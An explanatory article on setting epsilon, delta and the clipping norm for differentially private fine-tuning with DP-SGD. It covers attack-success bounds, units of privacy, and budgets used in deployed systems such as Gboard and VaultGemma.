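# Choosing Epsilon, Delta and the Clipping Norm for Private Fine-Tuning

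## What the three parameters do in private fine-tuning

Private fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to sensitive data, such as medical notes, emails or photographs, while limiting what the finished model can reveal about any one record. Differential privacy (DP) provides this limit by guaranteeing that a training procedure's output has almost the same distribution whether or not any one record is in the data. Epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) measure how strong the guarantee is. The clipping norm (C) caps how far one record can move the model at each training step. The usual training method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), combines this cap with random noise.

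Ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit, and it leaks training data. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the exact text it sees, so prompting the model with the words before a secret can make the secret the most likely continuation. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two small language models on emails from the Enron corpus, then prompted them with the text that preceded a phone number. When a number occurred once in the training data, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced it verbatim 33.5% of the time and Qwen-2.5-1.5B 44.8% of the time. For numbers that occurred five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%. (The Enron emails have long been public, so pretraining may account for some of this.) A secret can leak even when it is unrelated to the task. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization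 of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models to write follow-up plans from hospital discharge summaries. Given the text before a person's name and the first letter of the name, a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B reproduced the right name 91 times, compared with 25 before fine-tuning, though models of 8 to 12 billion parameters showed no consistent increase. Image generators leak too. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, recovered about 20% of the fine-tuning images in most cases by comparing a fine-tuned model with its public starting point.

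### The guarantee

Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ any two neighbouring datasets (datasets that differ in one record), and S any set of possible outcomes. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probability of any outcome with one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability with the other, plus δ. Either dataset can be D, so the bound holds in both directions. An outcome can be a particular set of model weights or anything that follows from them, such as the model completing a given prompt with a given phone number. Further computation on the trained model cannot weaken the guarantee, as long as it does not use the private data again.

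The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1, 20 at ε = 3 and 3,000 at ε = 8. Suppose a model trained without a patient's record would print her phone number with probability one in a million. With her record in the data, that probability is at most about 30 in a million at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with 20 from the factor and 10 from δ. If both parameters were zero, the model could learn nothing from the data. Researchers usually keep δ below one over the number of records, because the definition permits a procedure that exposes a record outright with probability δ.

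### What counts as one record

The definition doesn't specify what counts as a record. This choice, called the unit of privacy, comes before choosing ε and δ, because the same two values can protect a single sentence or everything a person has ever written. In the experiments in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), a record was a table of facts with its written description or, for a chatbot, one reply with the conversation before it.

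Long text has no such natural boundaries. Training code cuts it into fixed-length sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), and plain DP-SGD then protects each sequence separately. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to DP-fy ML* that sequence length therefore affects the privacy guarantee as well as model performance. The same ε covers far less text when sequences are 32 tokens long than when they are 128. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, used 512-token sequences to fine-tune a language model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Longer articles span several records, so the stated ε does not cover them as a whole.

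Protecting single examples is also different from protecting people, because users generally contribute several texts each. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) therefore argues for a user-level unit, where one record is all of one user's data. Papers sometimes mix the two units. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2022) defines neighbouring datasets as differing in one user's data, but its method limits the influence of single examples. The definition and the method agree only if each user supplied one example.

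An example-level guarantee of (ε, δ) implies a much weaker guarantee of (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) for a group of k examples. Ponomareva and colleagues work through a case where each user may contribute up to 20 examples. Even with a very small δ of 10⁻²⁴, an example-level guarantee of ε = 2 becomes a user-level guarantee of ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. They suggest lowering the cap on examples per user, or using a training method that protects users directly by clipping each user's combined contribution.

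### Neighbouring datasets

There remains the question of how two datasets may differ in their one record. Researchers use three conventions:

- Add-or-remove: one dataset contains a record that the other lacks.
- Zero-out: a blank record stands in for the real one, which keeps the two datasets the same size.
- Replace-one (also "substitute" or "edit"): any other record may stand in for the real one.

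Add-or-remove and zero-out guarantees mean practically the same at a given ε, but a replace-one guarantee is roughly twice as strong. In DP-SGD, removing an example changes the sum of the gradients by a vector of length at most C, while replacing one can swap a vector of length C for its opposite, a change of length 2C. Hiding a replacement therefore takes about twice as much noise as hiding a removal.

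The conversion is only rough because a replacement is one removal plus one addition, and the general rule for combining the two is loose. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) states the rule that an add-or-remove guarantee of (ε, δ) implies a replace-one guarantee of (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ). At ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε = 6 and δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴. Computing the replace-one guarantee directly for DP-SGD gives a tighter result.

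The choice between add-or-remove and replace-one matters most when membership is no secret. If everyone knows that a patient is in a hospital's dataset, the diagnosis is what needs protecting, so the replace-one convention fits. Pradhan and colleagues tested the difference by fine-tuning the last layer of an image classifier thousands of times, half of the time with a target record and half with a substitute built to be easy to tell apart from it. Their attacks distinguished the two groups of models better than the add-or-remove ε allows, and about as well as the replace-one ε allows. The closest match came from an attacker who could plant gradients directly, which few real attackers can do, but attacks using planted training examples also exceeded the add-or-remove bound when each batch included a large share of the data. Most DP software, including Opacus, reports the add-or-remove ε.

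### One step of DP-SGD

A gradient is the vector of changes to a model's parameters that would raise the training loss fastest, and ordinary training moves the parameters a little way against it. DP-SGD changes how the gradient comes about. One step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch. Each of the n records enters it independently with probability q, the sampling rate, so that the batch size varies around an expected value B = qn.
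2. Compute the gradient separately for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient g by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add noise to the sum: in every coordinate, an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
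6. Divide by B to get a noisy average, and move the parameters against it by a distance that the learning rate η sets.

With Z for a vector of standard normal noise, the whole update is

θ_new = θ − (η/B) · [Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + σC·Z]

Clipping is needed because a neural network's gradients have no known upper limit. Without it, a single unusual example could in principle shift the sum of the gradients by any amount, so no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. Clipping limits each example's contribution to C, so noise proportional to C is enough. DP-Adam clips and adds noise in the same way, then passes the noisy average to the Adam optimizer. Many fine-tuning runs freeze the pretrained parameters and train only a small set of added ones, so the clipping and noise apply to those alone. Yu and colleagues trained under 1% of the parameters of the language model RoBERTa-Large this way.

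Per-example gradients take extra computation and memory because standard software computes only their sum. Li and colleagues reduced this burden with ghost clipping, which computes the length of each gradient without storing the gradient, scales each example's loss by its clipping factor, and runs a second backward pass to get the clipped sum. Its memory use still grows with batch size and text length. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) reduces memory use further by using randomized estimates of the gradient lengths and adjusting the privacy analysis accordingly. The method matched the usual accuracy when fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on long documents.

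### A batch of three

Suppose a batch has three examples with gradients of length 0.05, 0.5 and 4, and the noise multiplier σ is 1. For simplicity, the gradients all point in the same direction, so their lengths add.

| | No clipping | C = 0.1 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second example | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Third example | 4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Length of the sum | 4.55 | 0.25 | 1.55 |
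| Noise per coordinate (σC) | none | 0.1 | 1 |

At C = 0.1, the second and third examples count equally, although one gradient was eight times as long as the other. At C = 1, clipping shortens only the third gradient and preserves the order of sizes. But the noise is ten times as large, so the first example's contribution of 0.05 falls from half the noise level to a twentieth of it. A low C therefore distorts the large gradients, while a high C adds enough noise to obscure the small ones. The best value for accuracy depends on the model and the data.

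The two columns are equivalent for privacy because, in both, each example can contribute at most C and the noise has standard deviation σC, a ratio of 1/σ.

### Which number comes first

In practice, whoever trains the model first chooses the unit of privacy and the neighbouring convention, then ε and δ. The batch size and the number of passes over the data determine the sampling rate and the number of steps. A privacy accountant, a program that tracks the privacy loss from repeated noisy steps, uses these values to calculate the noise multiplier σ. The clipping norm C doesn't affect this calculation, so the trainer can choose it for accuracy alone.

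The proof takes two lines. Write G for the noisy sum in step 5 and divide it by C:

G = Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + σC·Z

G/C = Σ clip(gᵢ, C)/C + σ·Z

Each term of the second sum has length at most 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, regardless of C. Since C is a fixed, public number, anyone can convert G to G/C and back, so the two contain the same information about the data and have the same ε and δ. This argument requires C to be chosen without using the private records. Trying several values of C on those records and keeping the best one causes additional privacy loss.

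A noise multiplier therefore carries over from one model or dataset to another far better than a clipping norm does. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that some papers use σ for the full standard deviation of the noise, with C already multiplied in. In those papers, a reported σ of 0.1 at C = 0.1 means a noise multiplier of 1, and entering 0.1 into a privacy accountant gives an ε that is far too large.

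### A typical published setting

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to turn tables of restaurant facts into sentences. Their default was ε = 3 and δ = 1/(2n) under the add-or-remove convention, with C = 0.1, an expected batch size of 1,024, a learning rate of 0.001 and ten passes over the data. They solved numerically for the σ that would reach the target ε exactly at the end of training. For a dataset of 40,000 records, these settings would give δ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, a sampling rate of about 2.6% and about 390 steps.

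Li and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-2's parameters, searching over learning rates and training lengths. The model scored 61.5 at ε = 3, 63.2 at ε = 8 and 69.5 without privacy on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written reference texts. They also planted random word sequences in the training data and measured how easily an attacker could extract them, on a scale where about 17 means that extraction is probably possible. Sequences that appeared ten times scored 17.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.3 after private fine-tuning at ε = 3.

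More recent work stays near these values. Szep and colleagues followed Li and colleagues' hyperparameter choices, with ε between 2 and 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Ramesh and colleagues used ε = 8 and ε = 16 on a six-billion-parameter model. The unit they protected was one 512-token stretch of an article, while Li and colleagues protected one restaurant's table and description, so ε measures protection of different things in the two papers.

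## What epsilon promises and how its value is chosen

Once a trainer has chosen a unit of privacy, ε sets a mathematical limit on how well any attacker can tell whether a given record was in the training data.

### From epsilon to attack success

In a membership inference attack, the attacker examines a finished model and guesses whether a particular record was in its training data. The attack's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies as members, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other records that the attacker wrongly calls members. A TPR means little without its FPR, because an attacker who always answers "member" has a TPR of 100%.

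The limit follows directly from the definition of differential privacy. Let D be a dataset that contains the target record and D′ the same dataset without it. Any attack sorts all possible models into those that lead to the answer "member" and those that don't. Let S be the set of models that lead to "member". The TPR is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S], the FPR is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], and the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

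The definition also holds for the models outside S, and with D and D′ swapped. This gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)

Both inequalities hold for every attack, so the lower limit applies. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 5% FPR | FPR at which e^ε · FPR reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
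| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 37% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% | 20% | 95.3% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.034% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.0045% |

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, and accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, or about ten false accusations. The attacker can expect to find fewer than one of the 100 members at ε = 1 and at most about two at ε = 3. At ε = 8, the guarantee would let the attacker find practically all of them. It meaningfully limits only attackers who keep false accusations below one per 3,000 non-members at ε = 8, or below one per 22,000 at ε = 10.

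These numbers are calculated for an attacker who knows the training procedure and every other record in the dataset, which few real attackers do, and who only has to decide whether the target's record was included.

### Why a single pair of values overstates the risk

The table also overstates the risk because it converts only one (ε, δ) pair into attack success. A training run with a given amount of noise satisfies many such pairs at once, with a larger δ for each smaller ε. These pairs form its privacy profile. Each pair sets an upper limit on the TPR, and the lowest limit applies.

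For a single release with just enough Gaussian noise for ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the (ε, δ) pair on its own allows a TPR of 99.97% at an FPR of 1%, while the full curve allows only about 25%. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data* (Bogdan Kulynych and Jean Louis Raisaro, 2026), an article from SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, gives a similar example in which the usual conversion shows a 99% risk and the tighter calculation gives 26%.

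An ε of 8 is therefore a much better guarantee than the table suggests when the noise comes from a method whose full privacy profile is known, such as DP-SGD. If we know only that a model satisfies (8, 10⁻⁵)-DP, the table gives the best available limit.

### Three tiers of epsilon

No calculation yields a correct ε, so researchers rely on conventions. Ponomareva and colleagues divide the range into three tiers and advise trainers to aim for the lowest one they can manage:

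- Tier 1, ε up to 1: a strong formal guarantee, though large models often lose so much accuracy that it is impractical.
- Tier 2, ε up to 10: a reasonable level of protection for many applications.
- Tier 3, ε above 10: a weak formal guarantee or none. Before releasing such a model, the trainer may need other evidence, such as audits (attacks that estimate a model's real ε), or may need to remove sensitive text from the data.

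The tiers assume the add-or-remove or zero-out convention, and either user-level privacy or example-level privacy with at most one example per user. A replace-one ε of 10 corresponds to roughly 5 on this scale. If each user contributed 20 texts, an example-level ε of 8 does not belong in Tier 2, because it becomes a user-level ε of 160 under the group rule.

Ponomareva and colleagues describe ε ≤ 10 as a widely used but undocumented goal, and they justify it with evidence from deployments, accuracy and attacks. Organisations that publish statistics had already used values in the low single and double digits. The US Census Bureau chose ε = 12.2 for a set of demonstration data, Facebook chose 2 for data on its users' movements, and Apple chose between 2 and 16 for data from its devices. The Facebook and Apple values cover only one day of one user's data, and daily values add up, so ε = 2 per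 day can reach 60 over a month.

The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from academic experiments. A RoBERTa language model fine-tuned at ε = 6.7 lost about 3% of its performance, while a T5 language model trained from scratch at a similar ε of about 6 performed 34% worse on its pretraining task. Fine-tuning loses less because the model has already learned most of what it needs from public text.

Ponomareva and colleagues cite experiments in which even very weak guarantees helped against attacks. At an example-level ε of 320, attempts to extract training data from a large language model succeeded 15 times less often than without DP. An attack that tried to reconstruct training examples became much less effective at ε between 100 and 10,000, with almost no loss in model accuracy.

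### Is a large epsilon privacy in name only?

Some researchers reject these higher values. An ε of 10 allows one added record to make some outcome 22,026 times as likely, which seems to offer little privacy. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, whom Ponomareva and colleagues quote, call such guarantees "DP in the name only". In some of their tests, training with a large ε protected models about as well as dropout or L2 regularization, which are standard ways to reduce overfitting and slow training far less. Clipping without any noise also defeats many known attacks, and if the protection comes from clipping, a guarantee with a large ε adds little.

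Ponomareva and colleagues reply that a finite ε holds against every attack, including those not yet invented, while an audit or a failed attack only shows that today's attacks do not work. A finite ε also lets a trainer measure whether the next version of a model is more private than the last. The real guarantee may be stronger than the stated one, because the standard analysis assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate update, while most trainers release only the final model.

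A formal guarantee of ε = 320 is worthless, so it cannot explain the attack results. Part of the explanation is that an attacker can guess membership correctly half of the time, while reconstructing a record means finding one answer among millions. If the model was trained without the record, the attacker can do no better than a blind guess, and adding the record can multiply the chance of success by at most e^ε, plus δ.

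Consider a random secret that appears in one record, and an attacker with a single guess. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the limits are:

| Secret | Chance of a blind guess | Highest chance at ε = 3 | Highest chance at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 50% | 97.5% | over 99.99% |
| A six-digit code | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 2.2% |
| A nine-digit number | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.003% |

At ε = 10 the yes-or-no answer has almost no protection, but the nine-digit number remains safe. In the ε = 3 column, nearly all of the risk to the nine-digit number comes from δ.

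*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez et al., 2025) proves a general version of this limit that uses the full privacy profile and covers singling a person out, inferring an attribute and reconstructing a record. The attacker's chance of success without the model replaces the FPR in the membership limit. The paper applies the general limit to the state-level data of the 2020 US Census, which have ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under the usual conversion, an attacker inferring an attribute could gain more than 99 percentage points over blind guessing. The paper's limit on that gain is 52 points in the worst case, and lower for traits that are rare in the population.

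This reasoning supports values near 10, but it can't explain the results at ε = 320, where e^ε is about 10¹³⁹ and no secret is long enough to benefit. The evidence at that value is purely experimental and depends on how much the attacker knows. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that attackers with as much knowledge as the definition assumes do almost as well as ε allows. A large ε is therefore easier to defend for a model whose main risk is reciting phone numbers than for one trained on the records of an HIV clinic's patients, where membership alone reveals a diagnosis.

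### Starting from a tolerated attack success

A trainer concerned with attack success can set the noise directly from a limit on it, without choosing ε. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) calls this attack-aware calibration. The trainer picks an FPR and the highest TPR to tolerate at that rate, for example 10% of members found at an FPR of 1%. A binary search then finds the smallest noise multiplier σ that meets the target, using the full privacy profile to compute the highest TPR any attack could reach at each candidate σ. For a run of 10,000 steps, the search takes about a minute on an ordinary computer.

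The usual method chooses ε by convention, solves for σ, and then converts the single (ε, δ) pair into a bound on attack success. That conversion overstates the risk, so trainers add more noise than they need for a given level of protection. Attack-aware calibration instead sets the noise directly from the target attack risk. In simulations, it needed as little as half the noise to guarantee the same bound on the attack's true positive rate (TPR). When Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews, it raised accuracy by as much as 18.3 percentage points at the same risk.

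The gain comes from adding less noise, not from a better training algorithm. Less noise means a larger ε, so the more accurate model also has the weaker (ε, δ) guarantee. The method shows that this weaker guarantee is enough to protect against the attack in question. In 2025, Kulynych and colleagues extended the approach to reconstruction and attribute inference. They needed about 20% less noise than earlier methods, and accuracy on a sentiment task rose from 52% to 70%. The task has only two possible answers, so 52% is close to chance, and the model had barely learned anything at the higher noise level. Gains of this size are unlikely on tasks where the model already does well.

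Setting a target for the attacker's advantage (TPR minus FPR) allows even larger cuts in noise, up to 3.5 times, but it can hide high risk at a low FPR, where an attacker identifies a few people with great confidence. Kulynych and colleagues calculate that capping the advantage at 50% could raise the TPR at a 10% FPR by about 30 points compared with the usual method, although the increase is smaller for Gaussian noise. They recommend fixing the TPR at a low FPR instead, but leave open which values to pick. No regulator has said whether finding 10% of members at an FPR of 1% is acceptable, so the trainer still has to decide, but a hospital's lawyers can discuss these rates more easily than ε = 8.

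Microsoft's *DP-SGD Calculator* is a simpler way to get the same kind of answer. The user enters the training parameters, and it returns the run's Bayes security, a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the model gives an attacker no extra information. It also converts that number into the highest TPR at a chosen FPR, or into the chance that an attack succeeds given the attacker's prior knowledge. The calculation assumes that the attacker sees every training update and that the dataset contains the most revealing records possible, so real models are likely to be safer than the calculated values.

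The calculator's formula is approximate, with errors of up to 0.015 in Bayes security. That matters little for a rough comparison but a lot for a trainer who wants to keep the TPR below 1%. Microsoft recommends a full privacy accountant for precise work. Bayes security is also based on the attacker's advantage, so the TPR at a low FPR is the safer figure. Microsoft gives the page's coloured risk bands as an example and tells users to decide what risk is acceptable.

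### Budgets in deployed systems and released models

Deployed systems show which values of ε organisations have accepted. Google states the guarantees for its keyboard, Gboard, in zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), a variant of differential privacy whose single parameter ρ converts into an ε for any chosen δ. The first Gboard model with a public guarantee, a 2022 model for Spanish next-word prediction, had ρ = 0.81, which gives ε = 8.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Google later launched about twenty more models with ρ between 0.2 and 2, or ε from roughly 4 to 15 at the same δ.

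| System | ε | δ | What one record covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, Spanish (2022) | 8.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | all data on one device |
| Gboard, English, earlier production model | about 7.8 (ρ = 0.641) | 10⁻¹⁰ | all data on one device |
| Gboard, English, new system (2026) | about 4.3 (ρ = 0.215) | 10⁻¹⁰ | all data on one device |
| SwiftKey (2025) | 14 | 10⁻⁸ | all of one user's data |
| VaultGemma 1B (2025) | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | a sequence of 1,024 tokens |

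The newest Gboard figures come from *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives only ρ, so the ε values in the table are conversions at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The system collects encrypted data from phones and trains on it inside secure hardware, which runs only programs that outsiders can inspect. In a live test with 3.5 million devices per group, a model with a third of the earlier privacy budget left typing speed and the rate of corrected suggestions unchanged.

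Better scheduling made much of this possible. The older system had to use phones whenever they were available, so one device could contribute up to eight times in 5,000 rounds of training. The new system has all the data before training starts, and it limits each device to three contributions, spaced far apart. Reaching ρ = 0.232 would have required a noise multiplier of 9.54 with the old schedule, but required only 5.16 with the new one. Daly and colleagues therefore lowered both ε and the noise, which no trainer can do by changing ε alone.

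Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard has a looser budget. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model pretrained on public text and fine-tuned on typing data at ε = 14 and δ = 10⁻⁸, which is Tier 3 on the scale of Ponomareva and colleagues. Models in Tier 3 need extra privacy measures, and Microsoft also replaced names and other entities with placeholders before training.

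Abouelenin and colleagues apply DP at user level, aiming to make users indistinguishable in the finished model. Their training code picks sentences at random but allows each user only one sentence per batch. Some users had typed about 67,000 sentences and others 20. With batches of about 65,000 sentences drawn from 280 million, the heaviest users would appear in nearly every batch and those with 20 sentences in about one of every 200. Users who appear in more batches lose more privacy, so a single ε of 14 covers everyone only if the accounting uses the heaviest users' rate.

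VaultGemma, Google's open-weight language model with one billion parameters, has the lowest ε in the table and the smallest unit, a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) trained it with DP from the beginning, under the zero-out convention. Their code packs documents into these sequences. A document can appear up to seven times in the training mixture, and each copy counts as a separate record. For someone whose writing fills ten sequences, the group rule turns ε = 2 into ε = 20. Gboard's ε of 4.3 covers everything on a device and may well protect a person better.

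### What low budgets cost in accuracy

The price of a given ε depends heavily on the amount of data. Ponomareva and colleagues argue that the useful question is how much data and computation a trainer needs for a good model at a reasonable ε. SwiftKey's results show this clearly. Abouelenin and colleagues trained the same small model with and without DP on two datasets and measured how often it predicted the next word correctly:

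| Users in the fine-tuning data | Without DP | With DP (ε = 14) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 17.05% | 16.31% |
| 6.8 million | 17.27% | 17.17% |

With about three and a half times as many users, the loss shrank from 0.74 points to 0.10. Few organisations that fine-tune on private data have millions of contributors.

Training from scratch at a low ε still lowers accuracy substantially, even with enormous amounts of data. VaultGemma was trained this way on 13 trillion tokens of text, in batches of about 518,000 sequences. It answered 52% of the school science questions in ARC-Easy correctly, compared with 71% for the similar non-private model Gemma 3 1B. The gap is widest on questions that depend on remembered facts, such as those in TriviaQA, where it scored 11% against 40%. Sinha and colleagues place its usefulness near that of GPT-2, a non-private model from 2019.

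In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues examined this weakness in fine-tuning. They trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, to write Wikipedia articles from their titles, and tested it on articles about AI and science that were newer than its pretraining data. A program split each generated article into single claims and checked every claim against the real article. The average share of supported claims was:

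| GPT-J 6B | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning added only four to five points, so even small differences are a large share of the gain. On the AI articles, the private model achieved about a fifth of that gain at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8. On the science articles, both private models achieved a little over a third. All the gaps between private and ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant except the one at ε = 16 on the AI articles. Fine-tuning with DP did no measurable harm to what the model already knew from pretraining.

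Five graduate students found a larger effect when they rated claims from 30 AI articles without relying on the program's verdicts. Among the articles the program had scored highly, they found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the claims made at ε = 16. The students often disagreed with the program, so its scores are better for ranking models than for measuring how often they are wrong.

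The private models filled gaps in what they had learned with invented details, and often repeated the same ones. Ramesh and colleagues found that DP spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely. The ranking of the words stayed the same on topics from the pretraining data, where errors did not increase, but it changed on new topics. A trainer who chooses ε only by perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, could miss these errors, because models fine-tuned at ε = 16 often had better perplexity than the ordinary model while getting more facts wrong.

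Differential privacy hides information that appears in only one record, so a model has to learn a new fact from many records. To find out how many, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, one occurrence per pass was enough. At ε = 30, the model needed 60 occurrences per pass, or 900 in total. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none of the facts, even those that occurred 60 times per pass. The test used a small model and only five facts at each frequency, so these thresholds are rough.

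## Setting delta: the rule of one over the dataset size

Researchers debate the choice of ε, but they usually follow a rule of thumb for δ and keep it below 1/n, where n is the number of records. The rule guards against procedures that satisfy the definition of differential privacy but still publish someone's record.

### Publishing records within the definition

Suppose a hospital holds n discharge summaries, picks one at random and publishes it in full. Take two neighbouring datasets under the replace-one convention, so that both have n records and differ only in record i. With probability 1 − 1/n the hospital picks some other record, and the output is the same for both datasets. Record i comes up only with probability 1/n. For every set of outcomes S, therefore,

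Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + 1/n

A hospital that publishes the record of one of its n patients, chosen uniformly at random, satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n and ε = 0, the best possible ε, even though it exposes a patient every time.

Now suppose the hospital goes through the records one by one and publishes each with probability δ. A given record affects the output only if it comes up, so this procedure is (0, δ)-DP. It exposes nδ records on average, and the chance that it exposes at least one is

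1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−nδ)

| δ | Records exposed on average (nδ) | Chance of at least one exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 1 | 63% |
| 1/(2n) | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1/(10n) | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1/(100n) | 0.01 | 1.0% |

Canonne (2021), in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, uses a close variant, an algorithm that publishes a random fraction δ of the database. Ponomareva and colleagues reach the same count by considering an attacker. In their example, a procedure produces a telltale output with probability δ if a certain record is present, and never otherwise, so an attacker who sees that output knows the record was in the data. If each of the n records has its own telltale output, the expected number of successful attacks is nδ.

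The value 1/n is an upper limit for δ. At δ = 1/n, the definition still allows a procedure that is more likely than not to expose someone, and halving δ only lowers that chance to 39%. A trainer who wants the (ε, δ) pair alone to make any exposure unlikely needs a δ perhaps a hundred times smaller than 1/n.

### Where the rule comes from

Ponomareva and colleagues trace the advice to choose δ far below 1/n back to a 2014 textbook by Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth. Dwork and Roth warned that a procedure with δ around 1/n can count as private while publishing the complete records of a few participants.

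Their warning rests on an older, stricter standard from cryptography, where a quantity is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n. This definition describes a trend as n grows, so it doesn't give a value of δ for a dataset of 50,000 records. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, point out that no absolute criterion exists for a negligible δ. Machine learning researchers still compare δ with 1/n, but many only ask that it be below 1/n, not far below. In 2025, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, described δ as usually on the order of 1/n in practice.

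### The conventions in use

Papers on private fine-tuning mostly follow one of four conventions:

- A fixed 10⁻⁵, whatever the size of the dataset.
- 1/(2n), which Li and colleagues used throughout their experiments.
- 1/n^c with c slightly above 1, usually n^−1.1. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, cite Ponomareva and colleagues for this form.
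- A "cryptographically small" value such as 10⁻¹⁰, chosen to be tiny for any realistic n.

In *Coupling public and private gradient provably helps optimization*, Liu, Bu and colleagues (2023) set δ to 10⁻⁵ for images and n^−1.1 for text, and called the choice "folklore". The table gives δ for four dataset sizes, with nδ in brackets.

| Convention | n = 6,000 | n = 50,000 | n = 87,000 | n = 1 million |
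|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ (0.06) | 10⁻⁵ (0.5) | 10⁻⁵ (0.87) | 10⁻⁵ (10) |
| 1/(2n) | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ (0.5) | 10⁻⁵ (0.5) | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ (0.5) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (0.5) |
| n^−1.1 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ (0.42) | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ (0.34) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ (0.32) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ (0.25) |
| Fixed 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ (6 × 10⁻⁷) | 10⁻¹⁰ (5 × 10⁻⁶) | 10⁻¹⁰ (8.7 × 10⁻⁶) | 10⁻¹⁰ (10⁻⁴) |

For datasets of ordinary size, setting δ = n^−1.1 makes δ about a third of 1/n. The product nδ is then n^−0.1, which falls very slowly as the dataset grows. It is 0.34 at 50,000 records and 0.25 at a million, and it reaches 0.1 only at ten billion.

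A fixed δ of 10⁻⁵ breaks the rule once n exceeds 100,000, and at a million records it would allow ten full disclosures. Researchers tend to use it on datasets just small enough to satisfy the rule. In *Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search*, Cattan, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2022) write that they care about δ far below 1/n, but they report results at 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images, so δ is half of 1/n. They also cite an earlier result on ImageNet at δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is almost exactly 1/n for its roughly 1.28 million training images.

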